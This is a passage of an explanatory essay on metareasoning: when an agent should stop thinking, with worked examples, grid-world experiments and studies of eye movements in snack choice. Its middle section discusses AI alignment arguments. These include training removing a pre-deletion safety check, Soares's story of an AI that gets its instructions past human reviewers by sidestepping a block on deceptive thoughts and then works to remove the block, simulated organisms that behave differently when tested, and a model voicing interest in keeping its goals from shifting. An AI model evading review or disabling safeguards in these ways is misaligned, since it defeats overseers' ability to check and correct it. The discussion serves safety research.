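Often there is no deadline, but every second of delay has a cost. Let $Q(t)$ be the quality of the answer after $t$ seconds, and let $C(t)$ be the total cost of taking that long, in the same units. The agent wants the largest value of

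$$U(t) = Q(t) - C(t)$$

The agent should keep thinking while $Q'(t) > C'(t)$, where $Q'(t)$ is the gain in quality per second and $C'(t)$ is the cost per second. With diminishing returns and a steady cost, it should stop when the two are equal.

Suppose quality follows the curve $Q(t) = 100(1 - e^{-t/10})$, which rises quickly at first and then levels off toward 100, and each second costs 2. The gain per second is $10e^{-t/10}$, so the agent should stop when

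$$10e^{-t/10} = 2, \qquad t = 10\ln 5 \approx 16.1 \text{ seconds}$$

At that point quality is 80 and the penalty for time is about 32.2, for a net value of about 47.8. The agent could still improve its answer by a fifth of the maximum, but the added time penalty would outweigh the improvement.

Small errors in timing do little harm here. Stopping after 12 seconds gives a net value of 45.9, and stopping after 20 gives 46.5. The penalty per second matters much more. Doubling it from 4 to 8 cuts the best running time from about 9.2 seconds to 2.2, and at 10 or more the agent shouldn't start.

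### Checking progress along the way

An agent can choose its running time before it starts, or it can watch its progress and decide along the way when to stop. Watching progress helps when similar-looking problems take very different amounts of time.

Suppose a program produces no answer until it finishes, and the answer is then worth 100. It takes 5 seconds on half of its problems and 30 seconds on the other half, and each second subtracts 2 from the net value. An agent that must fix the running time in advance can expect a net value of at most 40. Running for 5 seconds gives it a 50% chance of 100, minus 10 for the time, and running for 30 seconds gives it a certain 100, minus 60.

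Now suppose the agent can check after 5 seconds. Half the time it finds an answer and stops with a net value of 90. Otherwise it continues to 30 seconds and ends with 40. The average rises to 65.

Checking may carry a penalty too. If the penalty is 1 per check, checking every second until the answer appears would add up to 17.5 on average. The agent needs only one check, at 5 seconds, because an answer that hasn't arrived by then will arrive at 30.

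Hansen and Zilberstein give a general method for planning these checks. It uses what they call a dynamic performance profile, $P(q' \mid q, \Delta)$, which is the probability that an answer of quality $q$ will reach quality $q'$ after another $\Delta$ seconds. If $U(q,t)$ is the net value of acting at time $t$ on an answer of quality $q$, and a check costs $m$, the most the agent can expect is

$$V(q,t) = \max_{\Delta}\ \max\Big\{\sum_{q'} P(q' \mid q,\Delta)\,U(q',t+\Delta),\ \ \sum_{q'} P(q' \mid q,\Delta)\,V(q',t+\Delta) - m\Big\}$$

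The agent chooses how much longer to run, and whether to then act without checking (the first sum) or check and decide again (the second). Choosing $\Delta = 0$ in the first sum means stopping now. A designer can solve this problem in advance by working backward from the longest permitted running time. The agent then looks up the answer in a table, so deciding when to check takes very little computation.

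The myopic rule, which is based on only the next step, takes less computation. Hansen and Zilberstein proved that it is the best possible rule if checks take negligible time, the expected gain never increases as the answer improves, and the loss from each further second never shrinks. The 5-or-30-second program breaks the second condition. Its first second produces nothing, so an agent using the rule would give up immediately. Hansen and Zilberstein mention a similar difficulty with a real program for probabilistic inference, whose answers barely improve for some time and then improve substantially.

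Monitoring also requires the agent to judge how good its current answer is. It may have to compare the answer with a bound, such as a length that no tour can be shorter than, and use the gap to estimate roughly how much the answer could still improve. If the bound is loose, an excellent answer can seem to have a lot of room for improvement.

### Dividing time between planning the work and doing it

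In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) studied the related question of how much time an agent should spend deciding how to approach a problem before it starts solving it. They called this the metareasoning-partition problem. Thinking about the approach first may help the agent solve the problem faster, but it leaves less time to carry out the approach it chooses.

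Suppose the agent from the stopping example has a fixed deadline and can spend three seconds choosing a better method, which makes progress twice as fast. With a ten-second deadline, starting immediately gives a quality of about 63, while choosing a method first gives about 75. With five seconds, starting immediately gives 39 and choosing first gives only 33. The two approaches give the same quality at six seconds, because the agent makes as much progress in the remaining three seconds as it would in six with the old method.

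Metareasoning can also have diminishing returns. When it does, the agent should keep metareasoning as long as another second of it would improve the final answer more than another second of work on the problem would. An agent in a hurry should therefore often cut back on both metareasoning and problem solving, and may do best to use the first reasonable method it has.

### An experiment with costly planning

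Lin and colleagues tested whether an agent could make these decisions well without a profile measured in advance. In their simulations, an agent had to reach the upper right corner of a grid of 100 by 100 cells. At each step it could think for a while or make the move its current plan recommended, and both carried a penalty. On the simplest grid, it could move 11 cells at a time and the wind pushed it 10, so it made far more progress with the wind than against it.

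The planning program kept an upper limit on the cost of reaching the goal through each possible move, and lowered these limits as it worked. The metareasoner assumed that the next round of planning would lower each limit by no more than the last round had. From this it estimated how likely another round was to change the agent's move and how much the change would save.

The researchers ran each method 1,000 times in each condition. One simple baseline planned for a fixed number of rounds at the start and never again. Another planned at each step with a fixed probability.

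To measure how much an agent could gain from metareasoning, they defined the metareasoning gap as the expected cost of following the agent's starting plan, divided by the expected cost under ideal metareasoning. They couldn't calculate the cost under ideal metareasoning, so they used the cost of the best plan if thinking were free, which gives an upper limit on the gap.

| Grid | Cost of the starting plan | Cost of the best plan if thinking were free | Upper limit on the gap |
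|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, with different costs of thinking | 1089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| Wind, with different costs of acting | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Thinking and acting very costly in the first cell | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Wind moves the agent while it thinks | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
| The same, with a helpful wind along the top row | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

In the first two conditions, the metareasoner beat the best-tuned simple method at every penalty setting. This is a demanding comparison because the best number of rounds or the best probability changed with the penalties, and a real agent wouldn't know the right value in advance. On the third grid, thinking or acting in the first cell carried a penalty of 100, about ten times as much as elsewhere. The metareasoner learned to leave that cell quickly and think where the penalty was lower.

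The metareasoner did much less well on the fourth grid, where the wind blew the agent away from the goal while it thought. One to three rounds of planning at the start were nearly ideal there. The metareasoner did well in many runs, but in some the wind carried the agent into a cell it had never analyzed. With no record of progress there, it had to think again, and the wind then carried it into another unfamiliar cell. The helpful wind on the last grid made such mistakes easier to recover from, and results improved considerably even though the measured gap was smaller. The gap at the start is therefore only a rough guide to how useful metareasoning will be later.

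The design also contributed to the large gaps on the windy grids, because Lin and colleagues arranged the wind so that the starting plan was extremely poor. An agent with a better starting plan would have less to gain. They also tried predicting several rounds of thinking ahead, which should in theory correct the weakness of looking only one step ahead, but their results got worse because prediction errors built up.

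### When the profile comes from different problems

A measured profile describes only the problems the designer tested. Suppose the agent in the stopping example always thinks for 16.1 seconds, but its new problems take ten times as long to yield the same progress. It reaches a quality of only about 15 and a net value of −17, so it would have done better not to start. If the new problems instead take a tenth as long, stopping after 3.9 seconds would give a net value of 90, but the agent continues to 16.1 seconds and gets 68.

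Monitoring gives some protection because the agent can notice unusually slow progress. But the table it uses to predict further progress also comes from the old problems. An agent that has learned that slow starts usually lead nowhere will abandon a new kind of problem on which a slow start is normal.

In *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018) list further weaknesses of measured profiles. Building a profile often requires solving more than a thousand sample problems to completion, and any change to the program means building a new one. A profile also becomes less accurate if the processor or memory available to the program changes.

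They instead predict progress from the current problem alone. As the program runs, the agent records the quality of its answers, fits a curve to these measurements and extends it to predict later quality. It stops when it predicts that no later stopping time would be better than acting now. On traveling salesman problems with 50 to 90 cities, this method lost between 1.1% and 1.6% of the achievable value on average, while Hansen and Zilberstein's method with a measured profile lost between 1.8% and 3.7%.

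The difference was larger for a simulated robot that had to plan safe paths from random starting points. Across three maps, the robot scored between 87 and 88 with the new method and between 56 and 79 with a measured profile. Svegliato and colleagues attribute this gap partly to large differences between individual problems, which a profile averages out. They did not test how much of the gap came from measuring the profile on the wrong problems.

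Their method still requires the designer to choose a suitable type of curve, and the types they used assume diminishing returns. The method also requires visible progress. With the program that finishes after either 5 or 30 seconds, the agent would see only zeros until the answer appeared, and it could not use a curve fitted to those zeros to decide whether to keep waiting.

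## Arguments that the choice of thoughts shapes goals

An ideal agent's choice of thoughts follows from its goals, because a computation is worth running only if it could improve a decision by the agent's own standards. Suppose a program plans routes for delivery trucks, and its only goal is speed. One route passes a hospital. The program could work out how many patients the trucks would wake, but it has no reason to, because the number wouldn't change the route it picks. If it also had the goal of letting people sleep, it might do that calculation before picking a route.

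An ideal agent's goals influence what it thinks about, and its thinking changes what it knows and does but never what it wants. Real agents get their habits of thought partly from training or experience, and those habits can serve something other than the agent's stated goals or the ones its designers intended.

### A safety check that training removes

If the score used in reinforcement learning differs from what the developers wanted, the agent's habits of thought will follow the score.

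Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI agent uses 200 tokens to check whether another program still needs some old files before deleting them. In 99% of cases the check makes no difference. In the other 1% it prevents a mistake and raises the score by 1, so its average benefit is 0.01. If training subtracts 0.0001 from the score for every token, the penalty for the check is 0.02, and training will tend to remove it. At 0.00004 per token the penalty is only 0.008, and training will tend to keep the check. The penalty equals the average benefit at 0.00005 per token.

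In this example, the developers penalized the agent for the amount of reasoning it did. This also changed what the agent reasoned about, because the penalty most discourages thoughts that are rarely useful. As a result, the agent stopped checking, although nobody had decided that it should.

Now suppose each mistake really harms the company by 1,000 on the same scale, although the grader records it as one failed task and subtracts only 1. The check is then worth 10 to the company on average, which is 500 times the penalty for its tokens at the higher rate. The company would want to keep the check at any penalty up to 0.05 per token, but training will tend to remove it at any penalty above 0.00005 per token.

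Poor grading makes this worse. If the grader detects only half of the mistakes, the measured benefit falls to 0.005, and training tends to remove the check even at the lower penalty. The agent can also keep skipping the check after conditions change. If it moves to a job where the files are still in use 10% of the time, it will still skip the check, even though the benefit would be five times the penalty by this grader's measure.

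The agent may still prefer not to delete files that someone needs. If a colleague told it that a program was using the files, it might stop immediately. It behaves like an agent that doesn't care only because it never checks whether anyone needs them.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes a related case in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026). An AI largely wants to help, but its drive to score well makes its safety work sloppy. Redwood calls this "somewhat similar to the current situation" and proposes satisfying the drive, which can be done easily, so that the AI can concentrate on helping. In terms of the value of computation, an agent that will get a high score whatever it does gains nothing by thinking about how to raise it. But the agent then needs some other reason to do the work well.

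The file example assumes that training is precise enough to remove one kind of thought over an average difference of 0.01. A model might instead learn to be careful in general from tasks where checking often helps, and stay careful on tasks where it rarely does. It would count against the argument if developers raised the penalty per token and models cut their routine working but kept their rare checks. The example also needs some pressure toward brevity, which the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero lacked.

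### Blocking the thought but not the payoff

Developers might try to prevent deception by training an agent never to think about deceiving them. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that this could fail even if the training works as intended.

He imagines an AI that designs a new kind of bacterium and sends instructions to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it so thoroughly not to deceive that it cuts off any thought leading toward deception, including thoughts about how the operators review its work.

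One day the AI prepares its longest set of instructions so far. Before sending them, it checks for problems and notices that longer instructions have led to disproportionately longer delays. Extending the pattern, it estimates a greater than 1% chance that the laboratory will be stuck for 200 years. The delays actually happen because the operators stop to read long instructions and often reject them. But the AI can't think about the review, and it has no memory of the rejected instructions because its developers kept those cases out of its training.

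The AI can still investigate delays, since that habit is useful everywhere and nobody has trained it away. It learns that unfamiliar instructions also cause delays, and that the delays vary with the kind of questions the operators ask that day. Its next thoughts come too close to deception, so they stop. A part of the AI that detects stalled work treats this as an ordinary fault. It redraws the situation as an abstract network and searches for the best path through it, a method that has worked on other problems.

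In this network, the operators are points, and numbers on the connections represent how carefully each operator checks the AI's work. The search finds that sending a dozen or so smaller requests first and waiting for a particular weekday would get the instructions past the operators, although the AI never had a thought that its training classified as deceptive. The developers could extend the block to abstract networks, but that might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic.

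In the story, the AI then translates its solution back into ordinary terms and finds that every step makes sense there too, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why it got stuck. It concludes that its thinking fails on certain topics and starts working on a repair, which would remove the developers' safeguard.

Soares calls the details of the story unlikely. He claims more generally that the usefulness of deception is "a fact about the world rather than the AI". An agent that is good at discovering useful facts may discover this one by combining habits of thought that are harmless on their own, and developers can't remove those habits without making the agent less intelligent.

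As an invented example, suppose avoiding the review is worth 10 to the AI. Planning the deception directly uses thinking time worth 1, and the route through the abstract network uses thinking time worth 4. Without a block, the AI plans the deception directly and gains 9. With the block, it takes the longer route and gains 6, so deception is less rewarding but still worthwhile.

Soares sees two solutions. One is to build an AI whose goals would not in fact be served by deceiving its operators, so that however much it thought about deceiving them, it would always conclude that it shouldn't. The other is to make sure that the AI's thoughts never combine in a way that reveals the advantage of deception. He thinks this is possible in principle but would take a far better understanding of the AI's thinking than proponents of this approach expect. Among other things, they would have to anticipate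 that the AI might write a new AI to do the task and leave out the block on deceptive thoughts, since leaving it out is not in itself a deceptive thought.

The argument assumes that an AI's general problem-solving ability grows faster than the range of situations in which its aversion to deception works. Early success in training wouldn't refute this, since Soares expects the aversion to work while the AI is still fairly limited. Better evidence against it would be if models that had learned to avoid deception described in ordinary language also avoided it when researchers disguised the same choice as a scheduling or network problem, and did so more reliably as they became more capable.

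### Does the agent have to think about deceiving anyone?

*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* (2023) makes the same argument with an example that involves no thinking. In 2000 the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms that copied themselves and mutated. He wanted to limit how fast they multiplied, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Some organisms evolved to stop copying themselves during the test and start again afterward. When he made the test harder to recognize, the organisms began to speed up at random, so some passed by luck.

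Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking each family line and eliminating any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors. A commenter on the essay pointed out that this changed the normal environment, where the organisms had previously been free to multiply. Fast copying then had no advantage anywhere, so the organisms had nothing to gain by behaving differently during a test. This is close to Soares's suggestion of building an AI whose goals wouldn't be served by deception.

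The organisms evolved over many generations, and those that beat the test left more descendants. An AI model whose training is over doesn't face that kind of selection. The essay argues that a deployed AI can still search, by trying one way of thinking after another until something works. That is plausible for an agent that works for weeks and remembers what succeeded, but less so for one that starts afresh with every task.

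The essay's own remedy is to give the AI goals that include not deceiving people, so that it uses its full ability to notice when someone is being misled. This would require developers to find the AI's goals inside the network and steer them. One commenter objected that an AI could still misinterpret people's wishes when inferring them from feedback. Another remarked that if developers could read and set an AI's goals, they wouldn't need to worry about deception in particular, because they could give the AI the goals they wanted.

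### Could an aversion become a value?

Replies to *Deep Deceptiveness* raised a similar possibility. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who focuses on how the brain learns, thought the AI in the story was bound to fail because it merely flinched from deceptive thoughts, while applying all its intelligence to the bacterium and none to being honest. If it also wanted to be honest, and still wanted this after thinking it over, it would look for ways its plans might accidentally mislead people and count finding one as a success.

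A block on deceptive thoughts reduces the thoughts an agent can choose from, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to check whether its plans would mislead someone. Counting misleading someone as a loss does, as the value of computation shows. Suppose a plan is worth 10 to an agent but has a 30% chance of misleading someone, and finding out whether it will takes effort worth 1 on the same scale. If the agent merely has a block on deceptive thoughts, the answer won't change its plan, so the check has a value of −1. If the agent counts misleading someone as a loss of 20, the plan is worth 4 on average without the check. With the check, the agent drops the plan when it would mislead, which gives an average of 7, or 6 after subtracting the effort. The check then has a value of 2.

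Whether training can turn an aversion into a value is much less certain. Byrnes answered "Maybe, maybe not" and pointed out that nearly everyone finds ice cream rewarding, yet some people are happy to want it and others see the desire as an urge to resist. Another commenter was fairly sure that rewards and penalties would fail, because an AI would need considerable self-understanding before it could have stable values of this kind, and by then it might already be dangerous. Byrnes also noted that a penalty for deception looks the same to the AI as a penalty for getting caught.

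Another commenter suggested extending the aversion to deception to the AI's choice of what to think about, so that it would also avoid plans such as "think hard about how to get the benefits of deception without technically deceiving anyone". The AI might still stumble on a workaround, but it wouldn't look for one. This answers only part of Soares's argument, because the AI in his example was looking for the cause of a delay when it found its workaround. To avoid deception in such cases, the AI would have to recognize it in a finished plan, however it had arrived at that plan.

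Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, questioned the argument's focus on penalizing deception. He thought most people who want a non-deceptive AI hope instead to train it to report its own thinking faithfully. He also asked why the AI would use something as elaborate as an abstract network when there might be simpler ways around the block. Soares agreed that was a fair question. On faithful reporting, he replied that the problem would be the AI's lack of any particular wish to report its thinking, rather than ignorance of it, and that such a wish is hard to instill.

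### Desires that attach to thoughts

Byrnes also has a broader theory, based on the human brain, of how thoughts and desires interact. He expects it to apply to a future AI that learns in a similar way. In this theory, a brain judges its thoughts about possible futures rather than the futures themselves, and any thought emphasizes some things and leaves out others.

Byrnes gives the example of a prize that could be five lovely plates, the same five plates plus ten ugly ones, or five ordinary plates. Some people might choose the fifteen plates over the five lovely ones because they get more. They might also choose the ordinary plates over the fifteen, and the lovely plates over the ordinary ones, because the average quality is higher. Their choices would go in a circle. They want both quality and quantity throughout, but each comparison makes them think of only one. Byrnes notes that nobody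 has run this exact experiment, and one reader couldn't see why anyone would turn down the fifteen plates, since they could throw the ugly ones away. If directing people's attention to the number or the quality of the plates made no difference to their choices, that would be evidence against the idea.

In the cases so far, attention has affected a decision without changing any desire. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes learning facts from acquiring desires. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda doesn't change what a person wants, but someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it now wants to do it again. He proposes, as a first approximation, that the brain credits a reward to whatever thought is active when the reward arrives. A person who wins a prize might come to value hard work or a lucky pair of underwear, depending on which they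 were thinking about. If this is right, what an agent thinks about during a rewarding experience helps determine what it will want later.

A strong desire can then redirect much of an agent's later thinking. In *Plan for mediocre alignment* (2023), Byrnes imagines that someone has artificially made the idea of the moon extremely attractive to you. As you sit alone in an empty room and reflect on what to do with your life, thoughts that involve the moon appeal to you more than others, and eventually so do plans, philosophies and values that involve it. Byrnes considers making the concept of "human flourishing" attractive to an AI in the same way.

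Some rewards may also depend on what the agent is thinking. Suppose you could press a button that would destroy a distant planet of happy aliens and get your spouse a small bubble tea, and nobody would ever know. Byrnes argues that you would refuse partly because it is unpleasant to think about the aliens' suffering. An AI whose rewards depend only on its visible behavior isn't penalized for its thoughts in this way. Each time it breaks a rule without getting caught, its training makes it more likely to do so again.

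This makes attention important, because a person who never thinks about the aliens won't feel bad about them. An agent with such rewards could also learn to avoid the unpleasant thought and press the button anyway. Byrnes doesn't think rewards of this kind are enough for safety, and he thinks one of them, curiosity, makes the problem worse. Developers who reward or penalize detected thoughts also risk teaching a model to have thoughts that their detector misses. Byrnes largely accepts this objection in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026).

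An agent that understands how its desires change may try to control those changes. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to start wanting them. An AI could likewise avoid experiences, or perhaps lines of thought, that might change its goals. This would be useful if its goals were good, but harmful if the developers needed to correct them. Byrnes considers such avoidance a strong tendency rather than a certainty, since people often welcome changes in their desires as a sign of growing wiser.

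A commenter on the same essay disputed how much of morality comes from built-in reactions to other people's suffering, arguing that for most of history, people who saw slaves suffer every day had no objection to slavery. The commenter thought that much of the change since then came from culture and deliberate reasoning, which extended people's sympathies to cases that had not moved them before. On this view, the choice of thoughts matters just as much, but an AI could learn good moral judgment from human writing without having a brain like ours.

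It is also unclear how much of the theory applies to current reasoning models. Byrnes has in mind an AI that has separate systems for beliefs and desires and keeps updating its desires as it acts. The kind of training DeepSeek described gives one score to a whole chain of thought and answer, so no single thought receives the credit. Models also don't normally keep learning this way while people use them. One test would be to train two copies of a model on the same actions and rewards, but with different considerations in their written reasoning. If they made the same choices in new situations, that would count against extending the theory to such models.

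### Managing an agent's thoughts

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher with a background in neuroscience, proposes using an agent's reasoning to keep its goals stable. He calls this "System 2 alignment", after psychologists' term for slow, step-by-step thinking. It includes reviewing plans before the agent acts on them and training the agent to consider certain rules as it reasons. It also includes what Herd calls thought management, in which the agent or a supervisor periodically checks whether the current line of thought is worth pursuing.

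Developers have commercial reasons to build these tools. An agent that can research a question indefinitely might spend hundreds of dollars looking for a good restaurant. A spending limit might stop it before it found an answer, so customers will want agents that recognize when a line of thought is unproductive. Herd argues that the same process could detect thoughts that would change the agent's goals. It might flag a plan to hide something from users, or a decision that the word "person" covers more or fewer beings than before.

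He suggests giving the review to a different model, or to a fresh copy that hasn't seen all the earlier reasoning. An agent that has just talked itself into something is likely to approve it when asked again. A fresh copy might also be able to interpret the agent's reasoning after it has become hard for people to follow.

Herd is unsure whether any of this would work on a highly capable agent. The reviewer has to be able to tell what the agent is really thinking about, and an agent that knew about the review would have a reason to hide this. It would count against the proposal if reviewed agents still changed their goals as often as unreviewed ones while their written reasoning looked better. A more ordinary risk is that companies in a hurry would carry out the reviews carelessly.

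### When an agent thinks about its own goals

In a later essay, Herd asks what would happen if a well-behaved agent began to examine its own goals. He imagines a future Claude model comparing product reviews. After sorting the real reviews from the fakes, it asks itself why it did that, and answers that it needed to evaluate the product. It then asks why it was evaluating the product, and answers that the user requested it. Usually it would stop there and deliver the results, but it could also ask why it does what users request.

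Training encourages most of this questioning, because an agent that loses track of a subtask's purpose will do the wrong work. There is no obvious point at which the habit should stop. The agent might also learn something by questioning its most basic goals, since they are implicit in the network and neither the agent nor its developers know exactly what they are.

Herd worries most about the hypothetical situations an agent might consider. For example, it could ask how its idea of being helpful would apply if it ran the world. Its training probably included few examples like that, so its conclusion could be surprising. If it remembers the conclusion, one unusual train of thought could affect everything it does afterward.

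Training on long tasks discourages an agent from abandoning its assignment, because doing so earns a low score. Herd argues that this pressure weakens as it succeeds, because once the agent stops changing its goals during training, there are no more failures to correct. The agent may therefore end up with barely enough resistance to changing its goals in the situations it met in training, and a stronger temptation after release could overcome that resistance.

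There are reasons to doubt that this will happen. An agent that wants to fetch coffee won't get coffee by deciding to do something else, so it has little reason to question that goal, though it does have a reason to clarify what counts as coffee. An agent might also examine its goals and approve of them, or conclude that it has no deeper goals to find. Herd led Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, through such an examination by hand. It could follow most of his arguments but needed a lot of prompting to pursue them. It also expressed an interest, more or less unprompted, in preventing its goals from shifting.

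One conversation that Herd steered himself is weak evidence either way, and as of September 2025 he had found no experiment that tested the question directly. A useful experiment would have some agents reason at length about their goals, across many kinds of tasks, while others spent the same time reasoning about something else, and then compare how the two groups behaved. If they behaved the same, even in unfamiliar situations, the case for Herd's concern would be much weaker.

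### Changed goals and reinterpreted goals

Some of what Herd fears could happen without a change of goals in the usual sense. An agent could keep the goal of being helpful but come to a new view of what helping involves. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes treats this as a major danger of fixing an AI's desires in place. Desires refer to concepts, and concepts shift as an agent learns. Even if an AI remains as attracted to "human flourishing" as ever, its idea of what counts as flourishing may drift.

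People face new cases too, but Byrnes thinks they handle them by repeatedly checking how each possibility feels to them. That makes "flourishing" seem clearer than it is, because people use it partly as another word for "good". An AI without human feelings would have to extend the concept in some other way. The commenter who raised the history of slavery replied that Claude models already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes anticipates this kind of objection in his essay, where he points out that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a case that seems exotic can still resemble something in the training data.

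Suppose a hospital tells an AI agent to keep patient records private, and the agent then gives a researcher a table with the names removed but with birth dates and postcodes that could identify many of the patients. The agent may never have considered this risk, as with the file check that training removed. It may have considered the risk but decided that a table without names isn't a patient record, which would be a reinterpretation. Or it may have understood that the table would expose the patients and cared more about finishing the task.

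The hospital sees the same table in each case, but it can learn more by giving the agent further information and a similar request. If the agent had overlooked the problem, it should stop once someone explains that birth dates and postcodes can identify people. If it had reinterpreted the rule, that explanation may not be enough, but it should stop once the hospital makes clear that the rule covers any table from which someone could identify a patient. If it still hands over the table after that, privacy matters less to it than the hospital intended. The hospital would need records of the agent's earlier behavior to tell whether its goal changed or was like this from the start. The test also assumes that the agent doesn't realize it is being tested, because an agent that cared mainly about appearing obedient would stop as soon as anyone raised the subject and carry on when nobody did.

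## Experiments on where people look and how far they plan

Psychologists can record what a person examines before deciding, so they can partly tell whether the person overlooked a consideration or dismissed it. In some experiments, they track participants' eyes as they compare snacks. In others, they hide the payoffs in a puzzle and record which ones participants reveal before making a move. They can then compare these records with what an ideal agent would have examined.

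### Resource-rational analysis

For that comparison, researchers have to work out what would be ideal for a mind that thinks slowly and has other things to do. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe a procedure for doing this. A strategy is resource-rational if it makes the best use of limited time and mental capacity, with the cost of thinking counted. The procedure has five steps:

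1. Describe the task and what counts as doing it well.
2. State which mental operations people could use and what each one costs.
3. Work out which strategy gives the best results after subtracting those costs.
4. Compare that strategy's predictions with what people do.
5. If they differ, revise the assumptions about the task or the mind and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic.

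In symbols, step 3 looks for the strategy $h$, among all those a human brain can carry out, with the largest value of

$$\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(h)]$$

where $u$ is the worth of the result and the cost is mostly lost opportunity, since time and attention spent on one decision aren't available for the next.

Simon's satisficing can be resource-rational in this sense. Someone who wants to win at least $5 from one of seven gambles might take the second, which always pays more than $5, without looking at the other five. This can be the best strategy if each gamble takes effort to evaluate.

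Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, childhood development and experience have already given people good strategies for most of the decisions they face, so people don't have to work them out for themselves. Russell and Subramanian give much the same answer to the regress of thinking about thinking.

### Choosing between snacks

*Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* (Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths, 2021) applied this approach to eye movements. It used data from two earlier experiments in which people rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10 and then made 100 choices among snacks they had rated positively. One experiment offered two snacks at a time and the other three. A camera recorded which snack each person was looking at until they pressed a key to choose.

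People recognize a chocolate bar almost immediately. Callaway and colleagues assume that people who keep looking at it are working out how much they want it, perhaps by remembering or imagining eating it. The researchers also assume that people think about whatever they are looking at.

In the model, each tenth of a second of looking gives the person one noisy sample of how much they would like that snack. Let $\mu$ be their current estimate for the snack and $\lambda$ its precision, which is one divided by the variance. If $x$ is the new sample and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its noise, the updated precision and estimate are

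$$\lambda' = \lambda + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \mu' = \frac{\lambda\mu + x/\sigma^2}{\lambda'}$$

The new estimate is an average of the old one and the sample, weighted by how reliable each is. Estimates for the other snacks don't change. Each sample carries a small penalty, and moving the eyes to a different snack carries an additional penalty.

With the parameter values that best fit people's behavior, looking at a snack for one second reduces a person's uncertainty about it by 36%, and another second reduces it by only a further 13 percentage points. Switching to another snack carries the same penalty as about a quarter of a second of looking, so it makes sense to look at one snack for a while before moving on.

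The ideal policy is to look next at the snack where a look is most likely to change the choice. A look could show that the leading snack is worse than the runner-up, or that another snack is better than the leader. If a person's current estimates for three snacks are 6, 5 and 1, and all are equally uncertain, they should look at one of the first two. If they have barely glanced at the third, it might still be worth a look. With only two snacks, a look at either could reverse the order, so the person should look at the one they are less sure about. They should stop when no further look would improve the choice enough to justify the time and effort.

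Calculating this policy exactly for three snacks would take too long, so the researchers approximated it with a version of the weighted estimate used in Bayesian metalevel policy search. They also allowed for some randomness in where people looked. They fitted the model's five adjustable numbers to half of the trials, using the same values for both experiments, and tested the model on the other half.

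The model predicted several patterns that the researchers then found in the data:

- People tended to look next at the snack they had spent less time on. With three snacks, this held even when the researchers compared only the two that the person wasn't already looking at.
- With three snacks, people began by looking at the worst one about as often as the others, but soon looked at it less. With two snacks, they didn't.
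- Looks lasted longer when there were two snacks than when there were three. They also grew longer as a trial went on, except for the last one, which the choice cut short.
- After looking at two of three snacks, people sometimes went back to the first without ever having looked at the third. They did this more often when they had rated the first one highly.

The last pattern is especially good evidence for the model. Someone who scanned the snacks in a fixed order would look at the third snack next, and so would someone who always looked at whatever they knew least about. Going back makes sense if the first two already seem so good that the third probably can't beat them.

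The model also made some wrong predictions. With two snacks, it predicted that people would often look at only one before choosing, but they usually looked at both. It also underestimated how often they chose the last snack they looked at. With three snacks, it predicted first and second looks that were too short, and it overestimated how long people took over difficult choices.

### A model with different assumptions

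Jang, Sharma and Drugowitsch (2021), in *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior*, independently derived the ideal policy for choosing between two snacks and compared it with the same two-snack data, from 39 people. In their model, a person also learns about the snack they aren't looking at, but that information is noisier. The total amount of information is fixed, and where the person looks determines how it is divided between the snacks.

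Because there were only two snacks, Jang and colleagues could calculate the policy almost exactly. It depends on the difference between the two estimates, the time spent looking at each snack, and which snack the person is looking at now. Each combination leads to one of four actions: take the first snack, take the second, keep looking at the same one, or switch to the other.

They found that the settings that best reproduced people's behavior gave the unattended snack only about 0.4% of the information, which supports Callaway and colleagues' simpler assumption that it receives none. But simulated choosers did best when information was split evenly between the snacks, so the policy is ideal only for someone who has to concentrate on one thing at a time.

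Both models can explain why people tend to choose what they have looked at longest. Suppose someone expects a typical snack to be worth 3, but both snacks on the screen are worth 8. If they look at the first for a long time and only glance at the second, they might estimate the first at 7 and the second at 4, because a glance barely moves their estimate from 3. They would then choose the first.

This explanation depends on people expecting the snacks to be worse than they are. Jang and colleagues assumed that people expect an average snack to be worth zero, because participants had also rated snacks they disliked. Callaway and colleagues instead estimated the expectation from the data, and the best fit was a little more than halfway between zero and the true average. An expectation of zero matched the two-snack choices better but greatly exaggerated the effect in three-snack choices.

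### Looking after the decision

If this explanation is right, looking should matter more when both snacks are very good. In the example above, the difference in looking time created a gap of 3 between the estimates for two equally good snacks. If both were worth 4 instead of 8, the estimates would be 3.8 and 3.2, a gap of only 0.6.

Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, tested this prediction on data from four experiments with pairs of snacks. They measured whether the link between the last snack a person looked at and the snack they chose grew stronger as the combined rating of the two snacks rose. It didn't in any of the experiments, and in some it grew weaker. They also reanalyzed the simulations of Callaway and colleagues and found that the model had wrongly predicted a strong increase. The model of Jang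 and colleagues also predicted a dependence on overall value that the data didn't show.

The second test concerned choices that contradicted a person's own ratings. If looking at a snack makes it seem better, someone who picks the snack they rated lower has probably spent a lot of time looking at it. The chosen snack's lead in looking time should therefore be larger when the choice goes against the ratings. Across all six experiments they examined, the researchers found no significant difference in this lead. Here too, both models predicted patterns that weren't in the data. The model of Jang and colleagues, for example, predicted that people who took about 1.5 seconds to choose would tend to pick the snack they had looked at less.

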